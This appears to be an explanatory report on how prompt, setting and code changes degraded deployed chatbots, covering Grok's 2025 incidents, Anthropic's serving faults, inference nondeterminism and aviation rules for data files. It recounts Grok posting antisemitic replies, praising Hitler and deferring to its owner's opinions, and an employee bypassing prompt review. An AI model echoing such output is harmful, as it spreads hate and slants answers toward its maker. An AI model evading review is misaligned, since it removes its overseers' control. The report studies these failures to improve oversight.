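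The evidence for this episode is good because users saw the text itself and the company confirmed it. In a post that Windows Central quoted, Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should". He was partly right, because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read. But users found the line only after it had gone live, and they could easily recognize it as a problem because it named Musk.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. For several hours afterwards, the reply bot on X brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed these claims. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, the bot supplied them and then brought up attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).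 Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about a pitcher's salary. Platformer also reports that many of the replies were deleted and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, and VentureBeat reprinted it. The company called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, it said, but somebody had circumvented it. It announced three measures:

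- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems had missed.

VentureBeat noted that xAI did not say who had made the edit, exactly what it contained, or how it had got through. Outsiders could therefore confirm the strange replies but not the explanation for them. Grok's posts about a "rogue employee" added no evidence, because the model could have generated them from xAI's public statement. Without the missing details, outsiders also could not fully judge the remedy. A compulsory review works only if it also binds people senior enough to override it, and nobody outside xAI could tell whether such a person was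 involved.

Whoever wrote the May edit probably didn't foresee its full effect either. Someone who wanted to spread a political claim had little reason to attach it to baseball statistics, where it would look odd. An instruction in a system prompt can affect replies on any topic, even if it was meant for only one.

### Sixteen hours in July

The third episode did the most damage. On July 8, the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

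| Date in July 2025 (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" |
| By 6 | xAI deliberately adds new instructions on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims to the published prompt |
| 7, about 11 p.m. | A software update begins adding old instructions to the bot's prompt |
| 8, morning | xAI staff notice the replies and start investigating |
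| 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| 9 | Musk blames the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts" |
| 11, late evening | xAI apologizes and publishes a technical explanation |

The update was live for about 16 hours. In May, xAI had promised a round-the-clock monitoring team, but it says it noticed the July replies only in the morning. The monitoring limited the damage but was too slow to prevent it. Even if staff first saw the replies just before noon, the company took more than three hours to disable the bot.

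xAI's explanation survives almost complete in a copy on the website *Groks instructies*, and the passages that Engadget quotes match it. The company said the update affected "a code path upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepared the model's input before the model processed it. This software unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that the company had retired but not deleted.

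xAI blamed three of the 11 instructions in the set. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to pick up the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and barred Grok from repeating information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. If several users had posted antisemitic remarks, an instruction to reflect the thread's tone made an antisemitic reply more likely.

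A careful reader might have worried about the first line. The other two look like ordinary advice for writing on social media, and they would probably have done no harm in a friendly conversation about football.

### How xAI found the three lines

The company says it used "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. Engineers can delete one instruction from the prompt, generate new replies to the posts that drew bad ones, and count how many are still bad.

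Suppose Grok, given the full set of instructions, produces 40 antisemitic replies to 1,000 hostile test posts. Deleting the line about tone reduces the number to 10, deleting the line about engaging replies reduces it to 12, and deleting both reduces it to 1. The engineers would conclude that both lines contributed. The separate reductions, 30 and 28, add up to 58, which is more than the original 40, so the lines must have strengthened each other's effect.

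Because instructions can interact in this way, deleting them one at a time may not be enough. With 11 instructions, each of which can be present or absent, there are

2¹¹ = 2,048

possible combinations. Testing each with 500 replies would take about a million replies. xAI probably tested only some of the combinations in the few days before its statement. It published neither the counts nor the test posts, so outsiders cannot judge how much each line contributed or whether other lines mattered too.

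The method is still sound, and it relies on what the model does rather than what the instructions appear to mean. xAI also says that after deleting the added instructions, it simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. This was a reasonable test of the repair, but only for the kinds of threads that had already caused trouble.

### Approving a prompt and knowing its effect

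The February and May edits were failures of authorization. If xAI had blocked any prompt change that a second person hadn't approved, someone would at least have read the line about Musk and Trump before it went live. A reviewer who knew company policy could have rejected it on its wording alone.

In July, by contrast, xAI did not describe the software update as unauthorized, and its staff apparently didn't notice that the update had also changed the prompt. A bit comparison like the Shuttle program's would have required engineers to compare the complete text going into the model with the text they had approved, which would have revealed the 11 extra instructions.

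But xAI's staff could have found the extra text without learning what it would do. Somebody might have explained that the lines were instructions xAI had used before, and left them in. The Titan engineers accepted a similar explanation for their strange roll rates in 1999. To learn that the lines could produce praise for Hitler, xAI's staff had to run the model with those lines on the kinds of posts that X users wrote.

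xAI says that it does this before a release. It first tests the model, then tests the whole bot with its special system prompt and tools against a range of user types on X. The July update undermined those tests, because the bot that went live had instructions that the tested one lacked. A commenter in the online discussion *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* made this point about xAI's statement: a change to one component had invalidated the tests of the whole. The Titan's engineers had likewise tested its software with values other than those on the flight tape.

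Behavioral tests can also miss rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a test of 100 replies will contain no harmful ones about 90 percent of the time. Engineers would need to test about 3,000 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. They would also need to include hostile threads, since the July instructions were most dangerous where users were already being hostile.

In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI (2025) contrasted AI with aerospace engineering and argued that AI has too many uses for anyone to anticipate them all. This is a fair description, but it strengthens the case for testing every change to a prompt. The framework also lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards against misuse and dishonesty. xAI said the July additions led the bot to ignore its core values in some cases, so new lines can weaken a safeguard in a prompt even if nobody deletes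 it.

Deliberate edits can also have unexpected effects. The New York Times tracked Grok's answers to questions from an ideology survey. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The Decoder attributes most of the changes to short prompt edits such as "be politically incorrect". A reviewer who approved that phrase would have had little reason to expect Grok's answers on abortion to move left.

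### Whether the model's training contributed

xAI claimed that the root cause of the July failure was "independent of the underlying language model". It supported this by saying that no other service using its models had been affected. If that is true, it is good evidence that the bot's particular instructions and setting played a large part. It does not show that the model's training was irrelevant.

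Suppose that hostile posts draw an antisemitic reply 0.1 percent of the time with the normal prompt and 5 percent of the time with the added lines, a 50-fold increase. If a differently trained model given the same added lines produced such replies only 0.2 percent of the time, then the lines triggered the first model's failure, but its training made that failure far more likely. The lines would have exposed a fault that was already in the model, much as new input exposed an existing fault with the first STS-28 load.

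xAI has not published a comparison of this kind. Musk himself gave a reason to doubt the company's claim. On July 12, within a day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. The foundation model is the trained model underneath the bot, so he was blaming the part that his company had just cleared.

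Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it drew on had probably all played a role. A CBS News analysis described how xAI had instructed the people who helped train Grok to look for "woke ideology" in its answers. This makes it plausible that training contributed, but it doesn't link any particular training instruction to the posts of July 8.

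The published prompt may also have contributed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had added an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The company had also told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims after the antisemitic posts, but in its technical explanation it blamed only the lines that the update had added. Messing, an outside expert cited in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, doubted that the deleted instruction was the decisive cause. The timing supports him to some extent, since that instruction was in place by July 6 and the crisis came on July 8, after the update. However, the published instructions and the lines added in the update may have worked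 together.

xAI's preferred explanation was that the lines came from retired code elsewhere, but outsiders could not test this against the public record. The software developer Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the full history of xAI's published prompts. Its absence is consistent with xAI's explanation. It also means that publishing the prompts, the first remedy xAI promised in May, had not shown the public what the bot was running in July. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

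Grok 4, a new model released that week, provided clearer evidence that a prompt does not fully explain a model's behavior. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. The Decoder reported that nothing in the official prompt told it to do this. xAI said this happened because the model's reasoning had linked a request for its opinion with its maker (Willison, 2025).

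The company changed the prompt to require independent analysis and published the edit. An instruction can therefore correct a tendency that no instruction created, but only after someone notices the tendency in the model's output.

### What became of the promised controls

xAI continued to publish its system prompts for the rest of 2025. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and other features. Of the seven other developers it covered, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, only Anthropic published system prompts for its leading models. xAI was unusually open, even though its published files had not contained the lines it blamed in July.

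xAI then apparently stopped updating the published prompts. In September 2026, its GitHub page showed changes to several other projects that month, but the prompt files had last changed on November 18, 2025. The company had released a new model, Grok 4.5, on July 8, 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* (2026). xAI could be running the new model with prompts from the previous November, but that seems unlikely. The files still have some value as a record of 2025, but readers can no longer rely on them for Grok's current instructions.

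Nobody outside xAI appears to have checked the other two controls. xAI has not admitted another bypass of its review process, but this is only weak evidence that staff can no longer skip it, because a working process would leave few public traces. The company's June 2026 framework lists real-time alerts, user feedback and public comments on X as ways to detect incidents. This suggests that some monitoring continued, but it does not show whether people were watching the bot's replies day and night, or how quickly they could stop the bot.

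The 2026 framework also lists four triggers that may lead xAI to evaluate a model again between its yearly assessments (xAI, 2026): an updated model, a serious incident, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has materially changed. An edited prompt is not on the list. It could fall under the last two triggers, but only if somebody already suspected that the new wording was dangerous, and two of the three lines that xAI blamed in July 2025 looked harmless.

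## Sampling and serving settings: the faults Anthropic reported

xAI blamed all three of its 2025 episodes on text in Grok's prompt. A serving configuration also contains numbers, such as the temperature, and the software that applies those numbers to a model's scores. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of faults in this part of its systems, one covering August and September 2025 and the other March and April 2026. They describe six faults between them. Some were settings and some were code, and Anthropic did not trace any of them to the weights.

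### From scores to a token

A formula called *softmax* turns a model's scores into probabilities. It divides each score by the temperature, so a low temperature favors the highest-scoring token and a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

At other temperatures, the software may discard some candidate tokens before it draws one. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches p, so the number kept varies from step to step. For Claude, p is typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

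These settings affect one another. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a top-p of 0.8 keeps the first two at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it keeps only the first, which then has more than 80 percent of the probability.

### A decimal slip in the temperature

Suppose an engineer means to set the temperature to 0.2 but types 2.0, and the server accepts any value from 0 to 2. The range check would miss this transfer error because both numbers are within the range.

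To see the effect, take a step with two candidate tokens, one sensible and one wrong, whose scores differ by 6. With only two candidates, the softmax formula gives the wrong token a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(6 / T))

If the model faces the same choice at 100 steps, with probability p of drawing the wrong token each time, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Temperature | Chance of the wrong token at one step | Chance of at least one in 100 steps |
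|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 1 in 100 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.25 percent | 22 percent |
| 2.0 | 4.7 percent | 99 percent |

The tenfold error in the temperature makes the wrong token about 500 billion times as likely, because the temperature is in the exponent of the formula for token probabilities. The mistyped Centaur constant also had an effect far larger than tenfold, though for a different reason.

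A narrower range would catch this slip. For a coding assistant that never needs a temperature above 1, the server could reject 2.0. Comparing the loaded value with the approved one would also catch it. So would a short trial with the live settings, because the text would soon contain obvious errors. The opposite slip, typing 0.1 instead of 1.0, is harder to notice because the model still produces fluent text, but its answers vary less.

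Top-p can fail to remove wrong tokens when the temperature is set too high. Suppose that a step has one sensible token and 10,000 wrong ones, each with a score 15 points lower. At a temperature of 1, the wrong tokens share only 0.3 percent of the probability, and a top-p of 0.99 removes them all. At a temperature of 2, they share 85 percent, and the same top-p keeps about 9,880 of them. A top-k of 50 would keep only 49 wrong tokens, with less than 3 percent of the probability between them. Top-k is the better defense against this mistake, but a small k can also remove reasonable tokens when there are many of them.

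### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It offers the models through its own service and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three faults.

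| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Share of traffic | Setting or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From August 5; Anthropic began deploying the fix on September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8 percent at first, 16 percent in the worst hour | Code in the routing, made worse by a load-balancing change |
| Stray characters in replies | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Setting |
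| Faulty selection of likely tokens | From August 25 or 26; rolled back from September 4 | Haiku 3.5; probably some Opus 3 and possibly some Sonnet 4 | Not published | Code, including a compiler bug |

**Misrouted requests.** Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could process up to a million tokens at once. From August 5, its routing software sent some ordinary, shorter requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. The company does not explain why the answers were worse. This was close to an applicability error, since the servers were configured for other requests.

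On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. It was much smaller on the cloud platforms, at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many users. If each message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouted message. In practice the chances were not independent, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the server that had handled the first. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made their reports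 seem contradictory.

**Stray characters.** On August 25, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers of its own service. As a result, a performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic undid the change on September 2. Anthropic does not identify the wrong setting, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone chose a bad value or entered a good one incorrectly.

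**Faulty token selection.** The third fault began with an earlier repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones.

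A simplified example shows how a token can vanish in this way. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic used, a probability of 0.9 rounds to about 0.8984. Suppose one step calculates the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.9, and the next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step reads the 16-bit copy, it compares 0.8984 with 0.9 and discards the most probable token.

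On August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the rounding and removed the workaround, which it believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with an approximate version of top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

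The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it for Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, and *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, added that model to the affected list the same day. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k, which was slightly less efficient. Anthropic warned that the new code could slightly change which tokens a given top-p value included, so a few customers might need to adjust their setting.

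### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. It acknowledges that its evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For instance, if a stray character appears halfway through a calculation, the final answer may still be correct and pass the benchmark.

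Dilution probably hid the first fault as well. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score over all traffic cannot fall by more than 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer fails. A benchmark score from a correctly configured test server would not fall at all.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation because engineers could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

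Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment, and planned tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. The evaluations on customer-serving systems are the most useful of these measures for finding routing faults, because only those systems contain the real routing. The character test is easy to run, but it detects a symptom that Anthropic has already seen.

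All the traffic figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check how many requests each fault affected. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. It had a commercial reason to deny deliberately making its models worse to save money, but the technical detail makes its explanation believable, especially since it gave the compiler's developers a short program that reproduced the top-k bug.

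### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, Claude Code users began to complain again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributes the decline in quality to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Setting or code |
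|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Setting |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Code |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Setting (a line in the system prompt) |

Reasoning effort controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. More effort usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. With the default at "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so Anthropic made it the default and told users why.

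Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. The company eventually restored the higher default and called lowering it the wrong tradeoff. This was a value error, because the software used the value Anthropic had approved and Anthropic later judged that value to be wrong. The tests had apparently measured the difference in speed and ability reasonably well, but they could not show how much ability users would give up for speed.

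The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but removes it after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the cached text would already be gone, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once to reduce the amount of text it had to reprocess.

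A coding error made the deletion happen at every turn for the rest of the session. If a programmer returned after lunch and made five more requests, the model should have lost only its reasoning from before lunch. Instead, each request kept only the latest block of reasoning, so by the fifth request the model had lost most of its reasoning from the previous four. Users saw Claude repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also meant that later requests couldn't use the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly early.

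This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

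The third change was a line added to the prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline in its chosen evaluations, and released it with the model on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its April 20 release. The company does not say how many evaluations it ran, or whether 3 percent means percentage points. If it ran many, one score could have dropped by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. Anthropic did not need strong evidence to delete the line, because deleting it was easy.

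Anthropic had also applied a line intended for Opus 4.7 to two older models. That part of the mistake was an applicability error, and the company has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to release changes gradually if they might reduce the model's ability, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

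In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. The tests of live systems that Anthropic promised in 2025 might not have revealed the 2026 faults, because a test that sent requests directly to the model would bypass Claude Code's prompt, default effort setting and handling of old sessions.

### Why identical settings can give different text

Even without a fault, a model can produce different text from the same prompt and settings. At a normal temperature, this happens because tokens are drawn at random. At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so the text should in principle be the same every time.

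In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The company asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

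The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the other two fours disappear in the same way. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets

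(1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,008

which it rounds to 1,010.

A server changes the order of addition because it processes many users' requests together, in a *batch*. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a similar sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, some processors on the chip would be idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them and adds in pairs. With four requests, each processor can take whole sums and add from left to right. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their activity can change the last digits of your scores.

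This usually makes no difference, because the best token leads by a wide margin, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step and another token took the lead. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two texts then diverge. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares answers produced alone with answers produced in changing batches. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but after the first difference most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

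Thinking Machines Lab argued that the usual operations a language model uses to generate text give identical results if the whole batch is identical, so the answers do not vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. When it replaced three kinds of operation with *batch-invariant* versions, which always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same.

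Batch size may not be the only cause. Qi and colleagues recorded their near-tie with a single request on the server, using the default attention software on an NVIDIA H100 chip. Repeated runs gave different text until the researchers switched that software off. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the number and type of chips also changed the responses, particularly for models that reason at length before answering.

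The difference between Queens and New York City is harmless, but a changed token can also alter what an AI system does. In a single small test of 188 requests that required the model to call a tool, Qi and colleagues found that the composition of the batch changed the call in two cases, or about 1 percent.

Anthropic's assurance that it never reduces quality on purpose when its servers are busy may well be true, but load can still change individual answers. The top-k bug made results wrong, not just different, but only at certain batch sizes.

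Varying output also makes regressions harder to detect. The Shuttle's engineers could compare two memory images and demand an explanation for every bit that differed. If a model's answers change from run to run, a different answer after an update does not prove that the update had any effect.

### The cost of reproducible output

Reproducible output is possible mainly for people who run a model on their own servers. vLLM and SGLang, the two open-source programs discussed most in this research, both offer it as an option. It also works at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a *seed*, a number from which the software derives its random draws. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives 42 as the default seed, and users can choose other seeds to get different but repeatable answers.

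Making output reproducible slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts in the normal way, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version, and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent and recommended the reproducible option mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

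One request for reproducible output can slow down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and the rate fell to about 415.

Researchers have since proposed cheaper methods:

- Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then recalculate short stretches in a fixed way and redo any part that differs. Only requests that need reproducible output incur the extra work.
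- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. One generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for batch-invariant operations and 19.4 for normal ones.
- Qi and colleagues give the protected request a fixed position and width in a batch of fixed size. They measured a delay of less than 1 percent compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard AI software library, on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

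Each method's designers measured the gain themselves, and the models and chips differed between measurements, so the percentages are hard to compare.

The reproducible modes in vLLM and SGLang also work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and its use of stored text. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons with either of two versions of a key component. SGLang's passed them all with one version, but failed badly with the other when the server recalculated the same text in a different way. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every kind. A tiny difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged, so these failures would not necessarily have given users different answers.

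The Gemma result is consistent with vLLM's own claims. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists Llama 3.1, but not Gemma 3, among the tested models. Anyone who relies on the option for an unlisted model risks using it out of range.

Even a successful guarantee of identical results covers only one combination of model, hardware and software. Batch-invariant operations do not ensure the same result when an operator divides a model among a different number of chips. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) set out to solve this problem in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. A company like Anthropic, which uses three kinds of chips, would also have the problem of matching results between them.

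Qin and colleagues built a server program, Vosti, and formally proved that it gives reproducible scores on a single chip. It passed all their comparisons on seven models but was slower than the normal modes. They point out that a program that always returned zeros would also be reproducible, so their proof does not show that the scores are correct. The proof also assumes that the compiler works properly, and a compiler bug caused Anthropic's third fault in 2025.

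## When parameters can be verified apart from the program

IBM could change the Shuttle's steering coefficients with little extra testing because it had already tried the program with a variety of them. DO-178C, a civil aviation standard for aircraft software, sets rules for when engineers may rely on this argument. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in December 2011, after the last Shuttle flight. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C.

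DO-178C uses the term *parameter data item* for a set of data that affects how a program behaves without changing its executable code. Engineers store these data in a separate, separately managed file. *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives databases and configuration tables as examples. An I-load would also fit the definition.

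### The four conditions

Under section 6.6 of the standard, engineers may verify a data file separately from the program only if all of these are true:

- **Valid files:** Engineers have tested the program across its normal range and shown that it correctly handles every file with the defined structure and attributes.
- **Invalid files:** The program is robust to files with the wrong structure or attributes.
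- **Behavior:** Engineers can verify everything the program does as a result of the file's contents.
- **Records:** The project's records allow people to manage the data separately.

If any condition is not met, engineers should verify the program and data together. This wording follows an unofficial Chinese-English reprint, *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes in the standard, also describes the conditions on valid and invalid files. Zhong and colleagues, who work for China's aviation certification authority, treat separate management as part of what makes something a parameter data item. Neither the guide nor Zhong and colleagues' work restates the condition on behavior.

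The structure is the file's layout, and the attributes include each value's type, unit and permitted range. Engineers must write both down before they can test the program against them, so the conditions are only as strong as these definitions.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), a non-binding paper by a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, gives the example of an engine controller that uses a pressure sensor to calculate fuel flow. A sensor error could make the engine flame out. Because each sensor is slightly different, the manufacturer calibrates each one and loads a table of corrections into the controller. There could be thousands of tables, and most don't exist yet when the authorities certify the software. Engineers therefore define the table's size and the range of its values, and test the program with one or more sample tables.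 The manufacturer checks each real table when it tests the finished product.

A simplified formula shows why a few samples can be enough. Suppose that the controller finds the correction for the current temperature by interpolating between two entries in the table, c₁ and c₂:

corrected pressure = raw pressure + (1 − w) × c₁ + w × c₂

Here w is between 0 and 1. If every entry is between −5 and +5, the correction must be as well. Engineers can test tables with entries at both limits and have good reason to trust the program with the thousands of tables in between.

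But those tests don't show that a particular table is right for its sensor. If an entry should be −4 and somebody loads +4, the program will accept it, and the corrected pressure at that temperature will be 8 units too high. The Forum similarly warns that although flight control systems usually check whether their adjustment data are valid, an error within the valid range could still affect safety.

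### What engineers still have to check

Separate verification spares engineers from retesting the program, but they still have to verify the data. A second paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), on the standard's objectives for data files, quotes two requirements. The first is that each value must be correct, consistent with the other values, and within its defined attributes, and that the file must contain nothing that the requirements do not define. The second is that the verification must cover every element of the file.

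The second requirement is similar to measuring how much of a program's code the tests have run. One way to meet it is to record each value's test and its result. This requirement applies to software at Levels A to C, where A is the most critical, while the requirement for correct values also applies at Level D.

Engineers also need evidence about the tools they use. The Forum's 2020 paper calls for formal qualification of any tool that fills in the file if nobody verifies the contents. The Shuttle's designers had such a problem in 2009, when their tool ran without its propellant data and produced a plausible but wrong mass for STS-130.

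If the structure or attributes of the data change, engineers should consider whether the program needs changes and new tests. This guidance would have applied in 1982, when Shuttle programmers turned a fixed acceleration limit into an I-load and released the change without testing it.

Regulators treat these data as part of airworthiness. If an applicant wants to reuse software processes from an earlier project, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* calls for data processes that the agency has already accepted on a certified project, or new ones that follow DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* has a matching provision.

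Some developers test everything together even where they might not have to. Zhong and colleagues describe a flight data recorder whose separate data file set how much storage each kind of data received. Although the software was only Level D, the developers planned to retest both the program and the file after any change to the data. This meant more testing, but nobody had to decide whether a change could affect the program.

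### NASA's rule for loaded data

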